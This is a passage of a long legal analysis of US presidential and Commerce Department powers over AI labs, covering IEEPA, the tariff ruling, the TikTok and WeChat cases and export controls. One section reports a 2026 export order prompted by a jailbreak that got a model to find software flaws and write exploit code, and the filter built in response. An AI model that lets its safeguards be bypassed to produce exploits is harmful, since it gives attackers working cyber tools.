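The government might cite the Act's words "direct and compel" to make a lab hand over its weights, but it would first need to find a foreign interest in them. It would then have to explain why Congress wrote a separate and much narrower power to confiscate. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's orders requiring banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, but those assets belonged to Iran.

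**Confiscation.** The original Act let the president freeze property but not take ownership of it. Congress added a power of confiscation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The president can use it only while the country is in an armed conflict, or after a foreign state or foreign citizens have attacked it, and only on the property of foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack, or helped with them. The government has apparently used this power once, in 2003, when President George W. Bush confiscated Iraqi government funds in the United States. The government could use it to take an enemy government's shares in a lab, but not the lab itself.

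The president can require anyone to report under oath on a transaction that the Act covers, or on property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and to produce contracts and other records. He could require a lab to list its foreign customers and what they use its models for. Questions about safety tests on a model that the lab uses only in the United States would be much harder to justify.

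A company that obeys an IEEPA order is released from any obligation the order prevents it from meeting, and nobody can hold it liable for what it does in good faith under the Act. A lab that cut off a foreign customer on the president's orders would therefore have a good defense in an American court.

### Exceptions and penalties

IEEPA bars the president from regulating or prohibiting four kinds of activity, "directly or indirectly." Two of them, humanitarian donations and ordinary travel, matter little to an AI company. The third is personal communication that does not transfer "anything of value." This exception might protect a researcher's emails to a colleague abroad, but probably not paid access to a model.

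The fourth exception covers information and informational materials in any format. Its listed examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. Congress added the exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. A lab could argue that weights posted free online are a publication. The government would answer that weights are a tool, closer to software that runs a machine than to a book. How the exception applies to apps became a central issue in the TikTok and WeChat cases.

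The exception does not protect information covered by certain export controls or the espionage laws. Its wording on export controls still refers to two sections that Congress repealed in 2018, so the outcome of a dispute over model weights could depend partly on what that reference now means.

The First Amendment also applies. According to ASU College of Law, a federal court found in July 2025 that sanctions on the International Criminal Court probably violated free speech rights when applied to Americans who worked with it.

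Violating an IEEPA order carries far heavier penalties than violating the DPA. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs most sanctions, set the dollar figure in January 2025. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the inflation data used to adjust it, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

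If a lab challenges an order, the government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the lab. The U.S. Code's *Savings provisions* let the president keep a freeze in place after an emergency ends if he finds it necessary because of claims involving the foreign country or its nationals.

Section 1708 lets the president freeze the property of foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant cyber thefts of American technology. If a foreign company stole a lab's weights, the president could cut that company off from American banks and cloud providers. The lab could no longer do business with the company either, but it would face no limits on its own research.

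### A lab with a foreign sovereign fund as an investor

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund owns 8 percent of an American lab. The fund has no board seat and has promised to invest another $5 billion next year. The lab also rents a data center in the fund's home country. The president finds that the foreign government has been passing American AI technology to a rival of the United States, and declares an emergency.

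He could freeze the fund's shares. The fund would still own them but could not sell or vote them, and the lab would have to pay any dividends into a frozen account. He could also forbid the new investment. If the lab took the $5 billion anyway, the civil penalty could reach $10 billion.

The president could also stop the lab from paying the data center's landlord or running models there, and perhaps make it remove any weights stored on the site. Each of these orders concerns property or a transaction in which the fund or someone else in its country has a clear interest.

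Now suppose he also orders the lab to stop training its next model in Texas, arguing that a part-owner has an interest in everything the company owns. He could cite the words "any interest" and the *Global Relief* decision. But a shareholder owns shares in a company, not the company's computers or code. Under the Treasury's usual rule, sanctions on an owner extend to a company automatically only when sanctioned persons own at least half of it, and the fund owns far less. The Treasury could depart from its own rule, so the lab could not rely on it alone.

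The company's best argument is probably that the president's theory would reach too far. Foreigners own shares in nearly every large American company. If a small foreign stake were enough to bring a company under the Act, a president who declared an emergency could direct the domestic business of most of them, and the Senate report shows that Congress did not mean to grant that power. A court would probably reject the order to stop training.

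The terms of the investment could change the answer. If the fund had a right to a copy of the model, or could claim the weights if the lab failed to repay a loan, it would have an interest in the weights themselves. The president could then certainly stop the lab from sending the fund a copy, and he would have a better case for restricting other uses of the weights. A lab that expected a freeze could buy the fund out beforehand, but after a freeze it would need a Treasury license to do so.

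Writers on AI law disagree about how useful IEEPA would be. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists it among the more promising laws for tracking and licensing frontier models and hardware, and the Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* counts it among the powers the White House could use on AI. But a Lawfare analysis of whether a president could make labs submit their models for vetting found that IEEPA could be "dismissed fairly easily." The Act looks promising for controlling who abroad gets American AI, but weak for requiring every lab to get approval before releasing a model at home.

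### The tariff case

The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on IEEPA concerned tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and put tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. In April he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on nearly every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

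Two small educational toy companies sued in a federal district court in Washington, and five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. All won, and the Supreme Court took both cases. On February 20, 2026, it held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The toy companies' case was dismissed because they had sued in the wrong court, so the ruling took effect through the other case, *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*.

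**The majority.** The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson, gave several reasons why this did not include tariffs:

- The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the government admitted that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime.
- None of the nine verbs mentions tariffs or duties, though Congress uses such words when it delegates tariff powers.
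- The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.
- IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. If "regulate" meant "tax," part of the Act would be unconstitutional.

The government also argued that a president who may ban imports must be able to impose tariffs, a milder measure. The Supreme Court answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in the Act because they raise revenue.

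Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in relying on the major questions doctrine. To show how much was at stake, Roberts cited the government's estimate that trade deals resting on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine. Jackson added that the committee reports behind IEEPA showed that Congress meant to let presidents freeze and control foreign property.

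Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed with each other about the doctrine. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's power from the executive, while Barrett sees it as a way to find the most natural meaning of a text in its context, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, wrote in dissent that tariffs, like quotas and embargoes, are "a traditional and common tool to regulate importation" (quoted in Education Week, 2026). President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and a court upheld it under wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act that Congress reused in IEEPA two years after the ruling. Kavanaugh also thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to a foreign affairs statute.

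He doubted that the ruling would restrain presidents much, since other laws authorize tariffs. He also predicted that refunds would be a "mess," as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. The government had collected an estimated $160 billion to $175 billion in tariffs. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may hand its tariff power to the president because importing goods is a privilege, not a core private right.

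Trump ended the tariffs the same day and announced a temporary import surcharge under a 1974 trade law. But he kept using IEEPA to suspend duty-free treatment of packages worth up to $800, a use that a separate lawsuit had already challenged.

### What the ruling leaves for AI

The ruling does not stop a president from freezing assets or banning transactions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) predicts that most sanctions will survive, because the statute explicitly lists blocking and prohibiting. The Supreme Court also declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports. An order forbidding a lab to serve customers in a particular country would therefore have a much stronger legal basis than the tariffs did.

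A president probably cannot use the Act to raise money from a lab, for example by demanding a share of its foreign revenue. A Lawfare commentator who had filed a brief against the tariffs wrote that the decision on them seems to rule out any other financial exaction.

The majority described the nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." Both the government and an AI lab could use this line in a dispute. The government would say that the lab is plainly a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce, since every major lab sells abroad. The lab would say that the president may control its foreign commerce but not the rest of its business.

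A lab could also point out that the president was claiming a new power. Roberts gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly 50 years, and none appears to have used it to stop an American company from developing a product at home. Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* suggests that challengers can now raise the major questions doctrine against sanctions and trade controls too. But only three justices endorsed the part of the opinion that relied on that doctrine, and Cleary Gottlieb still expects courts to defer heavily to the president on national security.

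### Technology rules built on the Act

Presidents have already used IEEPA to write rules for the technology industry. Three sets of these rules matter to AI companies, and all three mainly concern foreign companies and customers.

**Technology from foreign adversaries.** In May 2019 Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American communications and computing. The order lets the Commerce Department ban or attach conditions to a transaction if the technology comes from a person or company that a foreign adversary owns, controls, can direct or has jurisdiction over. The transaction must also involve a foreign interest and pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's regulation (15 CFR part 791) counts China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the adversaries.

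The order and the regulation appear to remain in force. In June 2024 Commerce used them to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Commerce could use the same power to stop an American company from offering a Chinese AI model or installing Chinese equipment in a data center.

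An American lab's own model would not normally count as an adversary's technology. But Commerce's definition of a person subject to an adversary's jurisdiction includes Chinese citizens who are not US citizens or permanent residents, even if they live in the United States. Read very literally, the rules might cover a model that Chinese researchers on work visas helped build. Commerce does not appear to have read them that way, and a court would probably doubt that a rule against hostile suppliers was meant to cover an American lab's own staff.

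Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Commerce proposed a rule to do this in January 2024. The rule would also have made the companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models, as Biden's AI order required, and let Commerce restrict the accounts of particular foreign persons or countries.

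Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version, so cloud companies have no such duty under this rule today. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to require the AI reports but left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity checks. They would apply to a lab that rented out computers for foreign customers to run their own software, but probably not to one that only sold access to its models.

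**Investment in China.** In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive Chinese technology (Executive Order 14105), and the resulting Treasury rule took effect on January 2, 2025. Among other things, it bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also bars investments in companies developing AI for certain military and surveillance uses, regardless of compute. For some less powerful systems, the investor only has to notify the Treasury.

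An American lab therefore cannot simply buy a stake in a leading Chinese developer or set up a joint venture with one. The rule does not limit what the lab itself trains or who invests in it.

In December 2025 Congress put these limits in their own statute, as part of the annual defense policy act. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The 2024 rule applies until the Treasury replaces it. After that, the limits will no longer depend on a president renewing an emergency every year.

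## What did the TikTok and WeChat cases show about executive power over technology firms?

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to try to ban two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, from the United States. Federal trial courts stopped both bans before they took effect. In 2024 Congress passed a law against TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld it, but two presidents then declined to enforce it. These disputes are probably the best evidence of how courts would treat an emergency order against a popular software product.

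### The August 2020 orders

On August 6, 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13942 against TikTok, ByteDance's video app, and Executive Order 13943 against WeChat, Tencent's app for messages, social media and payments. He relied on the emergency he had declared in 2019 over technology from foreign adversaries rather than declaring a new one. His main reasons in both orders were that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain the data the apps collect on Americans and might use the apps for censorship and propaganda.

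Trump left it to the Commerce Department to decide which transactions to ban, and the department published its lists on September 18. The bans restricted the companies that keep the apps running but did not forbid anyone to use them. App stores would no longer be allowed to offer or update the apps, and hosting and network companies would no longer be allowed to carry them. Commerce also banned payments through WeChat. The WeChat ban was to start on September 20. For TikTok, the app-store ban was to start on September 27 and the rest on November 12.

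A president could try the same method on an AI lab by ordering cloud companies to stop serving it, rather than ordering the lab itself to shut down.

### The three suits

| Who sued | Court and judge | Date in 2020 | Main ground | What the court blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat users and a nonprofit formed to challenge the ban | Northern District of California, Laurel Beeler | September 19 | Free speech | Six WeChat prohibitions, nationwide |
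| TikTok and ByteDance | District of Columbia, Carl Nichols | September 27 and December 7 | IEEPA's exceptions; in December, also failure to consider alternatives | The app-store ban, then all five TikTok prohibitions |
| Three people who make TikTok videos | Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Wendy Beetlestone | October 30 | IEEPA's exception for informational materials | All five TikTok prohibitions, nationwide |

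All of these were preliminary injunctions, which preserve the existing situation while a case continues. The judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win or, in the WeChat case, had raised serious questions.

WeChat had 19 million regular American users, according to *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Many had no real substitute because they spoke little English and China blocks Western apps. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity that reached more than 400 mostly elderly or non-English-speaking clients through WeChat. Judge Beeler accepted that China threatens national security in general but called the specific evidence about WeChat "modest." The government could have barred the app from its own devices instead, as Australia's defense agency had done.

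Beeler did not accept the users' argument under IEEPA, which relied on the law's exception for personal communications. She could not tell from the evidence so far whether cutting off technical support for an app amounted to prohibiting those communications.

The TikTok challengers did better with IEEPA. The government argued that it was regulating deals between businesses, not anyone's videos. But the Act withholds the power to regulate informational materials "directly or indirectly." In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Nichols held that the ban regulated such materials at least indirectly, and he blocked the app-store part on the day it was due to start. Judge Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had refused the video makers a temporary order the day before Nichols's ruling, but reached the same conclusion as Nichols a month later in *Marland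 v. Trump* (2020).

The two judges disagreed about what "indirectly" means. Beetlestone looked at the ban's effect, which would have been to stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos on the app, while Nichols looked at its aims. In his December opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Nichols suggested that IEEPA might let the government shut down The New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but not for spreading Russian propaganda, even by cutting off its ink. TikTok also won under Nichols's test, because both Trump and Commerce had named propaganda as a target.

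This disagreement could decide a case about AI. Suppose a president used IEEPA to stop cloud companies from serving a model to people abroad, and his only stated reason was that thieves were using the service to copy the model. If the model's output counts as informational material, the order would have a fair chance of surviving under Nichols's test and a poor one under Beetlestone's. If he also cited the model's political answers as a reason, the order would probably fail both tests.

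The government warned that these readings would create an "IEEPA-free zone" for foreign apps. Nichols thought the argument had some merit but found no support for it in the statute, and Beetlestone replied that Congress had created the zone itself. Nichols did not doubt the government's security concerns, as a commentator for the legal site Lawfare pointed out. He held only that the government could not use this law to address them in this way.

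In December, Nichols also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Commerce had not considered waiting to see whether ByteDance would sell TikTok, and the government admitted that the ban would have taken effect even after a sale. That mistake alone was enough to block the ban. The Act does not cover the president, so the challengers could use it only because Trump had left the details to Commerce. Beetlestone noted that courts could still stop officials from carrying out a presidential order that exceeds a statute.

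President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided whether the bans were lawful. The district court rulings therefore do not bind other judges, though they may persuade them.

### The order to sell TikTok

On August 14, 2020, Trump separately ordered ByteDance to sell all assets that supported TikTok's US operations and to give up its American user data. He acted under section 721 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4565), which has little to do with defense production. It lets the president block or undo certain foreign investments in American businesses if credible evidence suggests that the investor might harm national security and most other laws are not adequate to deal with the threat. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews such investments. Trump's order targeted ByteDance's 2017 purchase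 of Musical.ly, a video app that it later merged into TikTok.

In some ways section 721 is a stronger power than IEEPA. The president does not have to declare an emergency, and the section has no exception for informational materials. Courts may not review the president's findings, but they can review whether the procedure was fair. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

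But the order did not produce a sale. CFIUS extended the November 12 deadline twice, eventually to December 4. Trump gave his informal "blessing" to a deal with Oracle and Walmart, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but it never closed. ByteDance challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, which put the case on hold in February 2021 so that the new administration could review it and negotiate. Officials later decided that ByteDance's proposed security agreement was inadequate, and the talks stalled.

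The president could use section 721 to remove a foreign investor from an American lab. Since 2018 the section has covered some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical information or a say in decisions. But the president could not use it to take charge of a lab with no foreign investors.

### The 2024 Act and TikTok v. Garland

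In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. Much like Trump's first ban, it forbids companies to distribute, maintain or update certain apps in the United States. But the Act names ByteDance and TikTok and lifts the ban if the owner makes a "qualified divestiture," a sale that ends the foreign adversary's control. ByteDance had 270 days to sell, until January 19, 2025.

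The president can add other apps if a foreign adversary controls the company, the app has more than a million monthly users who create and share content, and he finds a significant threat to national security. He must give public notice and report to Congress first. He could not add an American lab's app unless a foreign adversary controlled the lab.

IEEPA's exceptions limit only the president's powers under IEEPA, so TikTok could not use them against a separate act of Congress. It and a group of its users argued instead that the law violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) rejected that argument unanimously on January 17, 2025. The reasoning went like this:

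1. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sotomayor thought it plainly did.
2. They found that the law did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. Its purpose was to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. It therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.
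3. They gave weight to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, even without proof that it had done so.
4. They found the law narrow enough because it let TikTok stay if ByteDance sold it. The government did not have to choose the mildest possible measure.

The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The justices did not decide whether preventing this was a legitimate reason for the law, since they thought Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's argument, because "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow, and that a law aimed at "any other speaker" would need a separate inquiry.

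### Why the law was not enforced on time

Biden had one day left in office when the deadline arrived, and he said he would leave enforcement to his successor. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts that TikTok went offline and returned almost immediately. Trump, who had earlier tried to ban TikTok, was by then promising to save it. On January 20 he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the delay with four more orders in 2025.

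The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Trump did not use that procedure. App stores and hosting companies took a large risk by relying on his word, because the maximum penalty was $5,000 for each American user who got access to the app through a violation, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The attorney general wrote to assure the companies that they had incurred no liability.

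Courts rarely order the executive to enforce a law, so Congress had no easy way to make Trump act. The delay also gave him power that the Act did not, because for a year some of the country's largest technology companies depended on his promise not to sue them. A future AI law with severe penalties could put labs in the same position.

A joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake and users stayed on the same app, according to Techdirt's *tiktok ban* page, which is very critical of the deal. The stake is just under the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. The Act also rules out cooperation on the recommendation algorithm after a sale, but the president decides whether a deal meets that condition.

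An older law still bans TikTok from government devices if the app comes from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance." Government lawyers concluded in July 2026 that the administration could use the app again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

### How far do the lessons carry over to an American lab?

The cases support the view that Congress can do by a specific law what a president cannot do under a general emergency power, but the comparison is imperfect. Courts decided the 2020 TikTok cases on IEEPA's exceptions and the 2025 case on free speech grounds. The government also had a better case in 2025, after years of failed negotiations and with a law that let the app survive under a new owner. If Congress had passed Trump's WeChat ban word for word, Judge Beeler might still have blocked it.

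The cases also show that people outside the targeted company can challenge an order in court. TikTok creators could sue because they had money at stake; one earned $5,000 to $10,000 per video. A business whose product relies on an American lab's model could show a similar loss. If the lab was afraid to sue the government, its customers might therefore sue first.

But customers who sue today might win narrower orders. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not block a policy for everyone if a narrower order would fully protect the people who sued. Beetlestone found that she could not protect three video makers without keeping TikTok open to their millions of followers. An AI service is usually easier to divide, since a lab could keep serving the companies that sued and cut off the rest. The Supreme Court left open whether judges can still set aside an agency's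 entire rule, so customers would do better to challenge an agency than the president.

The biggest difference between TikTok or WeChat and a US-owned AI lab is that the lab has no foreign parent. That removes the foreign interest the bans were based on. It also makes *Garland* a weak precedent for the government, because the justices relied on an adversary's control over TikTok. An American lab could still face an IEEPA order about its foreign customers, and it would then want its model's output to count as informational material.

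Beetlestone's opinion suggests how a court might approach that question. She relied on *United States v. Amirnazmi*, a 2011 appeals court decision about a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. The appeals court held that IEEPA's exception protects mass-produced material but not material custom-made for a particular buyer. Model weights that anyone can download look mass-produced because everyone gets the same file, while a chatbot's answer looks custom-made because it does not exist until a user asks for it.

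A lab could reply that Beetlestone cared more about the scale of the exchange than about when each video was made. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users spreads a great deal of information, even if each answer goes to one person. Nichols also thought the Treasury rule behind the distinction went too far.

The exception for personal communications would probably help a lab less. Nichols held that a message stays protected even if the platform carrying it makes money, just as a letter does when the post office sells the stamp. But a lab that charges customers to use its chatbot is a party to the conversation as well as the one being paid.

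## Can export controls restrict what an AI company does at home?

Export controls can restrict who has access to an American lab's models, including foreign staff who work in the United States. Formally, they don't stop a lab from training a model with American researchers or selling it to American users. But in June 2026 an export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone, including Americans.

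The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. §§ 4801–4852). For years before the Act, presidents had kept export controls in force under IEEPA by renewing a national emergency. The Act requires no declared emergency and has no expiration date. It also lets officials act within hours and leaves courts little to review, which makes it at least as useful in a crisis as most laws written for emergencies.

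### Lists, licenses and letters

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that surveyed AI developers in 2024, runs the export control system. The U.S. Code requires Commerce to keep one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. Exporters may need a license for anything on the first list or for dealings with anyone on the second. BIS can attach conditions to a license and later suspend or revoke it. It can also seize items "in any form" that it believes someone is about to export illegally, which might include a drive holding model weights.

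BIS usually changes its lists by publishing a rule. To move faster, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company immediately needs a license for a particular item, customer or use. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

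A willful violation of export controls carries a maximum penalty of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, the same as under IEEPA. Commerce can also bar a violator from exporting.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a license to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted by News Times (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it removed both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

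The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and write code that exploited them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in any detail.

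Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it withdrew the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

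Commerce probably could not have ordered all of this directly under an export law. Anthropic made the promises because it wanted its models back.

### Is serving a model an export?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Sending weights abroad is an export. Giving them to a foreign person inside the United States is probably a deemed export, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rules exempt published software, so a lab that posts its weights for anyone to download would have a good defense. People who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would affect a lab's staff but not its customers.

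**Outputs.** The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks a model's explanation of how to build a controlled hacking tool could arguably count as an export. That theory might support a ban on such answers, but it is a weak basis for banning a whole model. Lutnick's letter did not identify any answers of this kind.

The government's case is weakest when it treats access to a model as an export, though the June order depended on that argument. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a person who types a prompt sees neither the weights nor the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

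Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is possible but laborious. The regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison may understate the risk, since distillation seems to work rather well, but Commerce would still have to fit distillation into the existing definition of a release.

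In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill does not appear to have become law. A lab could argue that the bill shows the 2018 Act does not already cover remote use.

Commerce has one power that doesn't depend on an export. The Act lets it control Americans' activities that relate to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services." It could probably use this to stop a lab from serving a Chinese spy agency. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence, but that regulation covers only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered the whole world.

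An American's use of a model in Ohio is not an export under any of these theories. The letter also required a license for "in-country" transfers, but the Act uses that term for transfers within a foreign country. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its other users. A lab that verified citizenship and residency could keep serving them, though business customers would be harder to check. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a California company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada. The lab would have needed to check each developer's identity as well as the company's.

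### A lab where a third of the researchers are foreign

Suppose Commerce requires a license to share a lab's newest model with any foreign person, and 100 of the lab's 300 researchers are foreign nationals. The requirement may not cover all 100, because "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and people with refugee status or asylum. News reports and Anthropic's own statement described the June order as a ban on foreign nationals, which is a broader term.

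| Researchers in the United States | Number | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens, including naturalized ones | 200 | No |
| Green card holders | 40 | No |
| Refugees and people granted asylum | 5 | No |
| People on work or student visas | 55 | Yes |

The lab would therefore have to take 55 people off the model, not 100. Those 55 could still work on other models and on published research. If the control covered only the weights, they could also keep using the hosted version, as any customer could. Under an order like the one in June, they could not use the model at all.

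The other 245 could carry on, but only inside the United States. A US citizen who took the weights to London on a laptop would be exporting them.

If Commerce limited the order to particular countries, fewer people might need a license. A researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian, because nationality under the regulation is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

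The damage from losing 55 of 300 researchers depends on who they are. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Over time, it could also make foreign researchers reluctant to join American labs.

### Rules on weights and chips

The Biden administration tried to control weights through a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the control list. Biden's reporting order had used the same threshold. The rule also capped chip exports to many countries.

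The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, saying it "stifled American innovation." That left the control list with no entry for model weights, which helps explain why Commerce needed a letter a year later. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year stayed below the 10^26 threshold, so the rule would not have covered them even if it had survived.

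A newer rule covers remote access to chips. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, which gave them computing power without importing hardware. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS applied the requirement to the chips, which are clearly exportable goods, so it didn't have to treat remote use itself as an export. The rule mainly affects cloud companies and their Chinese customers. It does not restrict an American lab that trains its own models on chips in the United States.

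### What could a court review?

TikTok won in court in 2020 partly because Commerce had broken the Administrative Procedure Act. A lab fighting an export order usually can't make that argument, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking and court review.

*Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) describes two kinds of claim that a company can still bring. The company can raise constitutional objections, and it can argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The test for the second claim is hard to meet. FedEx sued over its duty to screen packages for illegal exports and lost (*FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2020).

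Dong's example is a ban on charging fees for export licenses, which Dong argues the administration broke by demanding a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China. A lab could make the same argument if Commerce offered it a license in return for a share of its foreign sales. The lab would have more trouble objecting to a condition about safeguards, since the Act expressly allows conditions.

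The June order may have had a procedural weakness. Besides the military-intelligence regulation, Lutnick cited a section that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. If Commerce skipped a required process, a lab could point to a specific requirement that the department had ignored. The government would probably reply that interim controls exist to let it act before a long process ends.

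The company with Canadian developers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what either the 2018 Act or IEEPA allows. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may have left nothing for a court to decide. No court appears to have ruled on the company's claims.

### Can Commerce punish a lab for not cooperating?

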